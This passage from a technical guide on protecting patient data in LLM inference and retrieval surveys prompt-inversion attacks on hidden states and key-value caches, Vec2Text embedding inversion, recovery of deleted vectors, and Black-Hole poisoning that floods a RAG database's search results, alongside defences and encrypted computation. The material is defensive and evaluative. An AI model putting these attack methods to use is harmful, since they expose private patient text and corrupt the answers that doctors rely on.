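1. Run F on every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and keep the token whose state matches the first observed state.
2. Append every possible token to that one, and keep the token whose state matches the second observed state.
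3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 20 × 128,000 = 2.56 million trials. Without the left-to-right order, there would be 128,000²⁰ (about 10¹⁰²) possible prompts to check.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, made the procedure faster by calculating which tokens would most reduce the mismatch and trying those first. They recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, an early, very small model, without error. Each prompt took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when they tried tokens in random order. On a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position and recovered prompts of 10 tokens in about nine minutes each.

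They also proved that the map from prompts to hidden states is almost surely one-to-one. Write r(s; θ) for the hidden state at the last token of prompt s in a model with weights θ. For two different prompts s and s′, the quantity

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

is zero exactly when the two prompts give the same state. The operations in a typical model are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so h is too. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights for which the two prompts give different states, which rules out "zero everywhere". Training starts from random weights, and they show that no finite number of ordinary training steps can push the weights into the thin set. They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found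 no two alike.

Different prompts can still have states that are very close together, and the theorem guarantees no minimum distance between them. This matters once the clinic adds random noise, because two prompts can then produce the same numbers and the one-to-one property no longer applies. The recovery method is guaranteed to work only if the noise is smaller than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidate tokens. It also needs the state at every position. The last state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover it for future work.

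After a secret transformation, the states may still differ for every prompt, but an attacker who doesn't know the transformation can't compute the transformed states for a candidate text. The theorem doesn't establish whether the attacker can find the secret or succeed without it.

### Recovery from deep layers and through noise

Experiments have settled some of what the theorem leaves open. Dong and colleagues took hidden states from the middle layer of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the 16th of 32. At each position, they adjusted about 4,000 coefficients that together describe the token's embedding, then looked up the nearest real token, instead of choosing among 128,000 tokens from the start. From a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens, they recovered a text with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100, which combines the share of recovered tokens that belong to the prompt with the share of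 the prompt's tokens that were recovered. The errors in their other examples are often small, such as "boyfriend" for "friend" in a prompt about a family conflict.

Another attack works without the weights, as long as the attacker can run their own texts through the model and collect the hidden states. It uses a translation model, trained on about 9,500 general prompts and their hidden states, to turn states into text. The translation model scored 81.6 on prompts of around a thousand tokens. It did much worse on programming questions, which were rare in the training data.

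The search-based attack failed even under the weakest noise that Dong and colleagues added to the hidden states, but the trained attack kept working. When they instead added noise to the input embeddings, the model's MMLU accuracy dropped below 40% before recovery got noticeably harder, and enough noise to stop the attack reduced the model's accuracy to the level of guessing.

A better search can also cope with noise. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits the 65-billion-parameter Llama among four participants and makes the last one the attacker, which must work back through 60 layers. The method first searches for embeddings that reproduce the observed states, penalizing distance from the embeddings of real tokens. It then goes through the prompt from left to right. At each position, it takes the ten tokens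 nearest to the embedding it found and the ten that a small language model ranks as most likely to come next, and keeps the one that best fits the observed state.

On 150 airline reviews, this attack recovered 88.4% of tokens in the right position, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. Working back through only 20 layers raised the figure to 92%, so depth gave little protection. Names were harder to recover because they often consist of several tokens, and the attacker recovered 66% of names and other key terms completely. In one example, the attacker recovered nearly the whole review word for word but got the flight number JP650 wrong, as "pp250".

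Qu and colleagues then had each participant add Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, before passing the states on. The attacker still recovered 87.66% of tokens with noise of σ = 0.1 and 79.5% with σ = 1, a level that severely damaged the model's output. The output's perplexity rose to 14.2, meaning a second language model reading the text was on average as unsure of the next token as if choosing among 14 equally likely options. Rounding the states to 4 bits hindered the attack more but raised perplexity to 28.3.

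The noise gives little protection because it is small compared with the usual distance between tokens. At σ = 0.1, noise on a state of 8,192 numbers has a length of about 0.1 × √8,192 ≈ 9. In another Llama model with states of the same size, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the two closest prompts were less than 0.5 apart at the middle layer. Noise of length 9 could easily make an attacker mistake one of those prompts for the other, so the recovery guarantee wouldn't apply. But most wrong tokens are much farther away, and the attacker can use ordinary knowledge of language to choose among the few that are close.

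### Shuffled states and stored caches

Shuffling avoids the damage that noise does. The clinic puts the numbers in each hidden state in a secret order, and the provider computes on the shuffled list. A list of 4,096 numbers has far too many possible orders to try, but an attacker can sort the numbers instead, because shuffling doesn't change their values. If a candidate token gives (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) and the attacker observes (0.7, 0.3, −1.2), both lists sort to (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7), so the attacker can easily match them.

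Thomas, Zahran and colleagues showed in *Hidden No More*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, that attacks on shuffled hidden states work in practice. Their basic method works through the prompt one token at a time, using a language model to rank the candidates. It recovered prompts almost perfectly from ordinary hidden states. Extended versions did nearly as well on shuffled ones and broke three published privacy schemes. The schemes' designers had argued that reversing the shuffle was infeasible because there were too many possible orders, but an attacker can recognise the token without finding the order.

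The same danger applies to data that the provider keeps between requests. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses to process later tokens. The provider's software stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the cache takes up about 131 KB per token, or about 540 MB for a prompt of 4,112 tokens. The provider may keep the cache in case the user sends a follow-up question.

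*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) shows that secret shuffling doesn't reliably protect caches either. Its attack works out which tokens each block of the cache contains, then uses a language model to guess their order. After calibration to the particular model and secret, the attack identified every token, including in caches from vLLM, a widely used program for running models. It got some of the order wrong, but the reconstructed text was still very close in meaning to the original (a similarity of 0.947 out of 1). Changing the secret helped only until the attacker recalibrated. In a test on 602 prompts, the attack recovered 0.4% of the tokens with outdated calibration and all of them after recalibration.

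Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores hidden states is in effect storing the user's text, and should have the legal duties that come with storing it. A clinic negotiating a zero-retention clause should therefore make sure it lists caches and intermediate results as well as prompts and answers.

### Disguising the model along with the text

In covariant obfuscation, the clinic disguises its text and changes the model's weights to match. Lin and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, developed the method for data centres whose older chips can't run enclaves. The clinic draws up a secret substitution table for the whole vocabulary, in which "warfarin" might become "bicycle" and "ibuprofen" might become "seven". It rearranges the model's token tables in the same way, so that the altered model treats "bicycle" as the original treats "warfarin". The provider receives the prompt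 as nonsense. Unlike in ordinary split inference, the answer is also disguised, and the clinic translates it back.

The provider could undo this by comparing the altered weights with the published ones. To prevent that, the clinic adds noise to the token tables and multiplies the weights throughout the model by secret matrices that cancel out. If P and Q are matrices with PQ = I (multiplying by I changes nothing), a hidden state x and a weight matrix W give

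(xP)(QW) = xW.

The provider holds xP and QW but not x or W. The clinic can't use arbitrary matrices in the model's nonlinear steps, so it uses restricted changes there, such as reordering and rescaling.

Lin and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious provider and aim for adjustable security against attackers with limited means, rather than a guarantee against the strongest possible attacker. Some of their seven attacks compared weights, some tried to invert the hidden states, and others counted how often each token appeared, as a codebreaker would with a substitution cipher. In their headline result, the attacker recovered under 5% of tokens from DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. Among the smaller models, matching the weights recovered under 3% of tokens from the smallest, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It recovered 25% from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, though only 1.6% of the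 personal details. With half the recommended noise in the token table, an attacker recovered more than 30% of tokens from another 14-billion-parameter model.

Even with other texts from the same medical collection, an attacker using frequency counts had the right token among its top ten guesses only 3% of the time. But if the provider learns the wording of a single request, perhaps because the clinic uses a standard template, it can work out the substitute for every token in that request. Because the substitution table is fixed, the provider can then recognise those tokens in later requests until the clinic makes a new table and a new copy of the model.

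The loss of quality was mostly below three percentage points, with exceptions such as one Qwen3 model that fell from 89.6% to 82.2% on a test of physical common sense. Inference ran about as fast as before. The larger drawback for a clinic is that nobody else can use its altered copy of the model, so it bears the full cost of running it. The 70-billion-parameter model in the clinic example needs two accelerators at 16 bits. At $2 an hour each, they cost about $35,000 a year, however few questions the doctors ask. A hospital group could justify that expense more easily than a single practice.

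### Training the first layers to discard private details

*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) keeps ordinary split inference but tries to remove private information from the hidden states before they leave the clinic. The clinic runs four layers and adds a small network, called a privacy adapter, after each one. Each adapter compresses every hidden state, for example to 256 numbers, and then expands it to its original size. During training, a simulated attacker learns to recover the tokens, while the adapters learn to make recovery harder and still let the model predict the next word. A setting, λ, controls how much weight privacy gets.

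The theory behind the method uses mutual information, the number of bits that the transmitted states A reveal about the prompt x. For a prompt of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V, Noorbakhsh and colleagues derive the limit

chance of recovering the whole prompt ≤ (I(x; A) + 1) / (n log₂ V).

With 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the denominator is about 1,500 bits. If the states revealed only 150 bits, the attacker's chance of success would be at most about 10%. But this form of the limit treats all token sequences as equally likely, and real sentences are far more predictable. No one can calculate I(x; A) directly for a real model, either. The narrow middle of the adapter doesn't guarantee that I(x; A) is small, because 256 numbers hold 2,048 bits even at 8 bits each, and a token needs only 15. The protection therefore depends on what the adapters learned to discard, which only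 experiments can show.

The table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on medical text. Lower perplexity means the split model predicts the text better.

| Protection | Tokens recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 17.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 68.7% | 21.4 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 26.7% | 4,222 |
| Adapters, 256 numbers, λ = 0.5 | 53.7% | 60.1 |

Adapters allow a compromise between privacy and accuracy that noise doesn't, and they added less than 9% to the response time. But an attacker still recovers more than half of the tokens, and the model predicts the text much less accurately. Noorbakhsh and colleagues got better results with the 13-billion-parameter version, where the strongest privacy setting cut recovery from medical text to 18.4% but raised perplexity from 25 to 60. It also matters which tokens the attacker misses. In one airline review,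 the attacker recovered the name of the airline but got "LAX-G and" instead of the route code "RUN-SEY".

The 53.7% in the table comes from an attacker that Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained from scratch on the protected states. Their comparison of defences lists 51.0%, which matches the result for the attacker trained alongside the adapters. The gap is larger for airline reviews, 63.4% against 50.8%.

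### Testing against an attacker who knows the scheme

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and cryptographers have long followed this principle. Tests of these schemes should therefore give the attacker the published model, the protection method and any trained adapters. They should withhold only true secrets, such as the substitution table in covariant obfuscation, and let the attacker try to work those out.

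A defence also has to be tested against an attacker trained after the defence is finished. Noorbakhsh and colleagues demonstrated this with adapters that add a correction to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The attacker trained alongside the adapters recovered only about 50% of tokens, but a new attacker recovered more than 85% from the same states. The adapters had learned to mislead the first attacker while removing almost no information about the tokens.

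A test has to cover everything the provider can observe. Lin and colleagues switched on parts of their method one by one and found that noise and secret matrices together cut recovery from the hidden states to 0.8%. But an attacker could still recover 87% from the attention scores, which record how strongly each token draws on the others and were also visible to the provider. Recovery from the scores dropped to zero only after they also shuffled parts of the attention mechanism.

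A clinic can ask a vendor for results of this kind on the exact model and settings the clinic would use, or commission its own test. The tester invents a few hundred patient notes, sends them through the scheme, and runs both a search-based attack and one trained on other protected notes. The tester then counts how many names, dates and drugs the attacks recover, because an average over all tokens would also count words like "the". The tester should measure answer quality at the same settings, because otherwise a vendor could report privacy at a high noise level and accuracy at a low one.

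## Protecting documents kept by a database host

Removing names from a request doesn't protect the notes the clinic has stored with its database host. The host can still read them and change what a search returns.

### How the search works

The clinic's software first cuts long documents into passages, and an embedding model then computes an embedding for each. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the passages need to be of moderate length, because a long passage obscures its main point and a short one loses its context.

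To find the passages closest to a question, the database needs a measure of how similar two embeddings are. A common one is cosine similarity. For embeddings scaled to length 1, it is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Suppose that embeddings had two numbers instead of several hundred, and that the ibuprofen question was at (0.6, 0.8):

- warfarin note at (0.8, 0.6): 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
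- ankle sprain at (0, 1): 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80
- travel vaccination at (1, 0): 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

In a very large collection, comparing the question with every passage takes too long, so databases build an index that narrows the search. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that groups N embeddings into about √N clusters and searches only the clusters whose centres are nearest the question. With a million passages, the database could compare the question with 1,000 centres and then with the 10,000 passages in the ten nearest clusters. Another common index, HNSW, links each embedding to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question. Both indexes sometimes miss a passage that a full search would find, so a missing passage doesn't prove tampering.

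Disk encryption by the host protects the data from someone who steals a disk. The host can still see the notes, the embeddings, the searches and their results, because its own software decrypts the data to search it.

### Recovering text from embeddings

The clinic could encrypt the text with its own key and leave only the embeddings readable. Like the hidden states in split inference, however, embeddings contain enough information for an attacker to recover much of the text. The best-known method is Vec2Text, which John Morris and colleagues published in 2023. It works by repeated correction:

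1. A trained model guesses a text from the stolen embedding.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model.
3. A second trained model looks at the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the embeddings stop getting closer.

The attacker needs to be able to submit texts to the embedding model, as any paying customer of a commercial model can, but doesn't need the model's weights. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in their best setting.

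*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the method on two commercial models and an older open one, GTR-base. It used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the percentage of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
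|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related prompts were more like a doctor's searches than clinical notes, so the 47.4% is better evidence about the questions the clinic sends than about the notes it stores. Many of the prompts may also have been easy to recover because they used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". The results come from one training run per model and at most five corrections per text, and a more determined attacker might do better. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, after which the attacker could use it on any number of embeddings.

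### Records that survive deletion

When a patient asks a clinic to delete a note, the database may confirm the deletion but keep the note's embedding on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia passages in ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and deleted 500. Ordinary requests for those records returned nothing, but the index file still held all 500 embeddings because ChromaDB had only marked them as deleted. Database software often leaves deleted embeddings in place because removing them from an HNSW index would break the links that searches follow.

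Chakraborttii and colleagues found that FAISS, a search library, offered no way to delete from the HNSW index they tested. Their evidence on a third system, Weaviate, is weaker. They couldn't extract its embeddings, but its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletions.

They then ran Vec2Text on the deleted embeddings and scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how many words two texts share in the same order. The Wikipedia passages scored 0.207. On 1,000 invented clinical records, the attack recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but only 3.4% of drugs and no dates of birth. An attacker might therefore learn that a patient attends the clinic but not that the patient takes warfarin.

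On real intensive-care notes, the same attack scored only 0.009. After Chakraborttii and colleagues trained it further on medical text and let it consider more candidate wordings, it scored 0.232 on the records they retained. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from October, uses this case to warn that a low recovery score may reflect a weak attacker instead of a strong defence. A vendor could have run the original attack on unprotected notes and advertised a score of 0.009, so the clinic should always ask what the same attack recovers with the protection switched off.

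Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting an embedding when the clinic deletes it, then destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records and reduced the recovery score to zero. It protects deleted notes from someone who steals the disks later, but not from a host that copied the embeddings while they were readable. The scheme also produces a signed certificate of deletion, which can't rule out such a copy.

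### Tampering with the results

A host can add records, alter them, change their order or leave them out. The effect of adding records is the subject of Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*. Their "Black-Hole" attack places forged embeddings at the centre of the real ones, where almost no real embeddings lie. If V is the total variance of the embeddings, then typically

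- squared distance from an embedding to the centre ≈ V
- squared distance between two embeddings ≈ 2V

With enough dimensions, most pairs are close to these values, so a forged record at the centre can be closer to most questions than any genuine record. Real collections cover many topics, so Li and colleagues divided their collection into more than 3,000 clusters and put forged records at the centre of each.

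The forgeries made up only 1% of the database, but on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, they took between 65% and 81% of the top ten results, depending on the embedding model and the index. On two other collections they took between 30% and 59%. Poisoning the database also lowered a question-answering system's F1 score on HotpotQA from 51.8 to 37.0.

The most powerful attacker in Li and colleagues' study can export the whole database and insert records, as a hostile host could. Weaker attackers see part of the database or none of it. The study also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the questions in advance and can add only a few records without being noticed. Both assumptions underestimate a host. A host that receives readable questions can answer one with a forged note and leave the stored collection untouched. It can also do the clinic's patient more harm with less effort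 by dropping the warfarin note from the results.

Li and colleagues also tested filtering out forgeries by removing records that turn up in suspiciously many test searches. This cut the forgeries' share of HotpotQA results from 77% to 7%, but only from 93% to 92% when the attacker placed them near typical questions instead of near the stored texts. The clinic would have to run this check itself, and a dishonest host could give it a copy without the forgeries to examine.

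### Searching disguised embeddings

If the clinic encrypts its embeddings in the ordinary way, the host can't compare them. Several schemes try to hide the embeddings while keeping them searchable. One of the simplest is a secret rotation. The clinic multiplies every embedding, including the question's, by a secret matrix T that preserves lengths and angles. For a question q and a note d,

(Tq) · (Td) = q · d,

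so the host finds the same notes as before, at almost no extra cost.

Chakraborttii and colleagues tested this on 500 deleted Wikipedia embeddings. Vec2Text scored 0.207 on unprotected embeddings, 0.073 on rotated ones, and 0.215 once they had undone the rotation. It also scored about 0.073 on pure noise, since fluent text shares a few words with almost any article. So the rotation stopped this attack completely, but only while T stayed secret. In their scenario the attacker reads T from the server's settings, which wouldn't be possible if only the clinic held it.

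A host may not need to steal T, however. If embeddings have 768 numbers and the host knows the text behind 768 suitable records, perhaps because they are standard leaflets, it can embed those texts itself. With the plain embeddings as the columns of a matrix X and the rotated ones as the columns of Y,

Y = TX, so T = YX⁻¹.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) notes that attackers can sometimes match two sets of embeddings even without knowing any pairs in advance. ASPE, an older family of searchable encryption, has a similar weakness. *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (2025) proves that several strengthened versions of ASPE also fail against a host that knows some of the unencrypted records.

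Distance-preserving encryption adds noise to make recovery harder. In SAP, the version Kermarrec and colleagues tested, the clinic multiplies each embedding by a secret factor and adds a small random change. Searches ran about as fast as on unprotected data. Liu and colleagues' survey cites a distance-preserving scheme that cut Vec2Text's score on BLEU, another measure of shared wording, from 83 to 12 out of 100. But the host still sees roughly which notes resemble each other. If it can guess the embedding model, it can label groups of notes by comparing them with public texts. More noise hides more but makes the search worse. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) offers a partial remedy that keeps the order of distances between a question and the notes, which the search needs, while scrambling the order of distances between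 the notes themselves.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, replace each document's embedding in the database with the embeddings of ten questions about the document. A language model writes these questions, which are called shadow queries. In tests on documents cut to 32 tokens, word overlap between the recovered text and the original fell from about 0.91 to 0.27, or to 0.34 against an attacker who knew the scheme. Search quality mostly stayed close to normal.

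These scores may overstate how well the method protects patient notes. A good shadow query for the March note would be "Which patients take warfarin?", and an attacker who recovers that question learns the private fact without recovering the note's wording. The host also receives the doctor's own question as an ordinary embedding. The clinic needs ten times as many embeddings and a language model to write the shadow queries. It would have to run that model itself to avoid sending the notes to another company.

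### Hiding which records match

None of these disguises hides which records the host returns. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what that can reveal with five searches of an encrypted medical database, which return records {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6}. Three searches return at least one of records 1 and 2, and two of those return both, so their link has strength 2/3. Four searches return at least one of records 4 and 5, but only one returns both, so their link has strength 1/4. The links suggest two groups, perhaps heart patients and skin patients, though the host can't yet tell which is which.

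If the host also knows the category of a few records, it can spread those labels along the links. With 1% of labels known, Zhang and colleagues labelled 84.3% of records correctly on the dataset where the attack did best and 27.8% on the one where it did worst. The attack also worked against real software that uses distance-preserving encryption. Replacing record numbers with random codes doesn't help if the codes stay the same between searches.

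Stronger schemes let the host compute similarity scores on encrypted embeddings without seeing the embeddings or the scores. Kermarrec and colleagues compared two of them on the same hardware. EMVP took 4 times as long as an unprotected search, and BNTM took 22 times as long. BNTM also lets the clinic check that the host computed the scores correctly. In both schemes, the host still learns which cluster each question targets. If the clinic then asks the same host for the five matching notes, it also learns which records matched.

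Private information retrieval lets a client fetch an item from a server without revealing which one. The server has to process the whole collection for each request, because skipping a record would show that the client didn't want it. Tiptoe, a search system built this way, took about 190 times as long as an unprotected search in Kermarrec and colleagues' tests. The technique is awkward to use with a linked index like HNSW, since each step along the links needs another private request. *Amora* (2026) points out that in one such system, each request transfers an amount of data proportional to √N and returns a single embedding with its links.

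A search system that hides the question may still expose the documents. *PILLAR* (2026), a faster private search system, assumes that the documents are public. Kermarrec and colleagues say that Tiptoe hides the stored embeddings as well as the question, but the protocol they describe encrypts only the question. The clinic would need to confirm that Tiptoe hides the embeddings before using it for patient notes.

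The table compares the options. In every row, the clinic also encrypts the text of the notes with its own key.

| Protection for the search | What the host can still see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Embeddings, questions' embeddings and matching records | Almost none |
| Secret rotation | Exact similarities and matching records | Almost none |
| Distance-preserving encryption (SAP) | Approximate similarities and matching records | Somewhat less accurate results |
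| Shadow queries | Embeddings of generated and real questions, and matching records | Ten embeddings per note and a local language model |
| Encrypted scoring (EMVP) | The cluster searched and any notes fetched afterwards | 4 times the search time |
| Encrypted scoring with checks (BNTM) | The same as for EMVP | 22 times the search time |
| Private information retrieval (Tiptoe) | The timing of searches, and possibly the stored embeddings | 190 times the search time |

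### Detecting altered and missing notes

Encryption alone doesn't guarantee that the clinic gets the right notes. To detect changes, the clinic can keep a hash of each note on its own server. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and it changes completely if anyone edits the text. If the host changes "warfarin 5 mg daily" to "warfarin stopped", the hash of the returned note no longer matches the stored one, and the assistant rejects the note.

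Now suppose the host leaves out the note and returns the sixth-closest one instead. The clinic receives five genuine notes, and all five hashes match. The assistant sees no mention of warfarin and may tell the doctor that ibuprofen is safe.

Digital signatures have the same limitation. The clinic signs each note before uploading it and then needs to keep only its key, not a list of hashes. It should sign the patient's number, the record's number and the version along with the text, or the host could pass off one patient's note as another's. An outdated version still has a valid signature, so the clinic also has to know which version is current. Signatures take little computation, but they don't hide the notes from the host. They let the clinic discard forged records, but if eight of the ten records in a list are forged, only two genuine notes remain.

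To prove that a list of results is complete, the host would have to show that no other note in the collection is closer to the question than the last one on the list. This is easy for an alphabetical list, where two neighbouring names prove that nothing lies between them. No single ordering of embeddings works for every question. The proof therefore has to cover the search itself, and the clinic needs three things:

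- a commitment to the collection, a short value that fixes every current record so that the host can't later drop one or use an old copy
- an exact description of the search procedure
- evidence that the host followed this procedure on the committed data for this particular question

Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *V3DB*. The host commits to each version of the collection. When a customer challenges an answer, the host uses a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the data, that the published procedure gives exactly that answer. Producing proofs only on request saves work but makes rare tampering hard to catch. If the clinic challenges 1% of answers at random, it will soon catch a host that tampers with hundreds of them, but a host that hides the warfarin note once has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

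*Atlas* (2026) offers proofs for searches of an HNSW index. These proofs would expose a host that used an old index, stopped the search early or favoured certain records, but they don't show that the index was built properly. A host could commit to an index in which no link leads to the warfarin note, then truthfully prove that a correct search didn't find it. To prevent this, the clinic would need to build the index and compute the commitment itself before uploading anything.

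Much of this machinery is unnecessary for a collection as small as the clinic's. An embedding of 768 numbers at 4 bytes each takes up about 3 KB, so 100,000 notes need about 307 MB. The clinic's own server can easily store and search these embeddings. The host would then keep only encrypted, signed notes, and the assistant would request the five it needs by number. If the host withheld one, the assistant would detect which number was missing. The host would still see which encrypted notes the clinic fetched together, and could group them as Zhang and colleagues did. Fetching a patient's whole file each time would hide which notes answered the question, but the host could still see that someone had looked up that file.

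## Computing on data that stays encrypted

A clinic can encrypt its stored notes so that the database host can't read them, but the model provider normally has to decrypt the notes in each request before computing on them. Two cryptographic methods remove that need. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several servers compute together, each holding a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. In homomorphic encryption, one server computes on the encrypted data and returns an encrypted result that only the clinic can decrypt. Unlike shuffling hidden states or adding noise to them, these methods come with proofs that, under stated assumptions, the servers can't feasibly read the input. They are also thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

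### Splitting numbers between servers

The simplest way to split data is secret sharing. In this example, all arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. To hide the number 7, the clinic picks a random number from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and sends it to server A. If that number is 60, the clinic sends 48 to server B, because 60 + 48 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7. Server A learns nothing about the secret from the 60, because the clinic picked it at random and every possible secret matches exactly one number that B might hold.

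Suppose the model has to multiply the secret by a public weight of 5. Each server multiplies its own share, and the clinic adds the results:

- server A: 5 × 60 = 300, which leaves 98
- server B: 5 × 48 = 240, which leaves 38
- clinic: 98 + 38 = 136, which leaves 35

The clinic gets 5 × 7 = 35, although neither server held the 7 or the 35. Each server can also add its own shares, so the two can apply a matrix of public weights without exchanging messages.

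Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, and a model does this whenever it compares one token with another. The servers can use a Beaver triple, which consists of random numbers a, b and c = ab that they received as shares in advance and that neither knows. To multiply x by y, they reveal x − a and y − b to each other, which look random, and use

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

Each server can compute its share of the right-hand side on its own. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, a review of 62 systems, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) count one round of messages for this kind of matrix multiplication.

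### Computing on ciphertext

A simplified version of an early homomorphic scheme shows how one server can manage alone. The clinic's secret key is 10,007. To encrypt 7, the clinic adds a small random multiple of 101 and a large random multiple of the key:

- encryption: 7 + 2 × 101 + 3 × 10,007 = 30,230
- server's work: 5 × 30,230 = 151,150
- decryption: 151,150 leaves 1,045 after division by 10,007, and 1,045 leaves 35 after division by 101

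Real schemes use far larger numbers, since anyone could guess this key. Cryptographers call the small multiple of 101 noise. It hides the secret, but it grows with every operation. The server's computation raised the secret plus noise from 209 to 1,045. If the server had squared the ciphertext instead, the total would have been 209² = 43,681. Because that is larger than the key, the clinic would have decrypted 17 instead of 49.

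Fully homomorphic encryption solves this with bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext without decrypting it. Most language-model systems use a scheme called CKKS, which does approximate arithmetic on thousands of packed numbers at once. In the setup used in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), a refreshed ciphertext allows 13 multiplications in a row. Each bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on an H100, a data-centre accelerator, which is roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needed 5,890 bootstraps to process one 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B.

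### Why a transformer is harder

Language models are transformers, and much of a transformer's work is multiplying and adding. However, each layer also contains steps that are neither. Softmax turns a list of scores x into positive weights that add up to 1:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

This requires exponentials and a division. GELU, a function that lets large positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones, uses the bell curve. Normalisation rescales each hidden state by dividing by a square root.

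A server using CKKS has to replace these functions with polynomials. A polynomial is accurate only over a chosen range of inputs, and a wider range needs more multiplications and therefore more bootstraps. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation …*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the ranges on sample texts and widened them by a factor of 1.2. An unusual prompt could still produce a number outside the range, where the polynomial may be badly wrong, and the server can't see the number.

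To keep the range small, they used an identity that doubles the scores after softmax:

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / (softmax(x)₁² + … + softmax(x)ₙ²).

Squaring softmax's outputs and dividing each square by the sum of the squares has the same effect as doubling the input scores. For example, outputs of 0.25 and 0.75 have squares of 0.0625 and 0.5625, which become 0.1 and 0.9 after the division. The server can therefore start with scores divided by 4, whose exponentials are easy to approximate, and apply this step twice. Most layers of Llama-3-8B needed two doublings, and the last layer needed five.

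Each doubling still includes a division. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that division was the computationally demanding part of softmax and moved it to TFHE, a scheme that can look up a function's value in a table. An earlier system that used plain tables, which have only about 2,000 entries, for every awkward function raised perplexity by 116% on average. Yu and colleagues reduced the average increase to 1.4% by splitting the table into segments, estimating values between entries with straight lines, and keeping CKKS where it was faster.

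MPC systems also approximate functions, but their main overhead is the messages the parties exchange. *CryptoGen* (2026) replaces GELU with zero for inputs below −3.2, the input itself above 3.2, and a polynomial in between. The parties have to apply the right rule without learning which one it was, which takes several rounds of messages. If a token required 1,000 rounds, with a network delay of 20 milliseconds per round, the servers would spend 20 seconds waiting.

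Das and colleagues conclude that these functions take up most of the time in private inference, whereas matrix multiplication takes up most of it in ordinary inference. But when Fan and colleagues adapted an older design to Llama-3-8B, matrix operations took 76% of the time, largely because the server kept converting the same weights into the format that CKKS requires. Reusing the converted weights and rearranging the data cut the total time from 1,652 to 366 seconds.

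### How fast homomorphic encryption is now

Researchers usually time the prompt, which the model processes all at once, separately from each new token of the answer. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the fastest prompt times, at 21.6 seconds on eight workstation cards and 25.3 seconds on eight H100s. For generation, *Cachemir* (2026) keeps the model's key-value cache encrypted.

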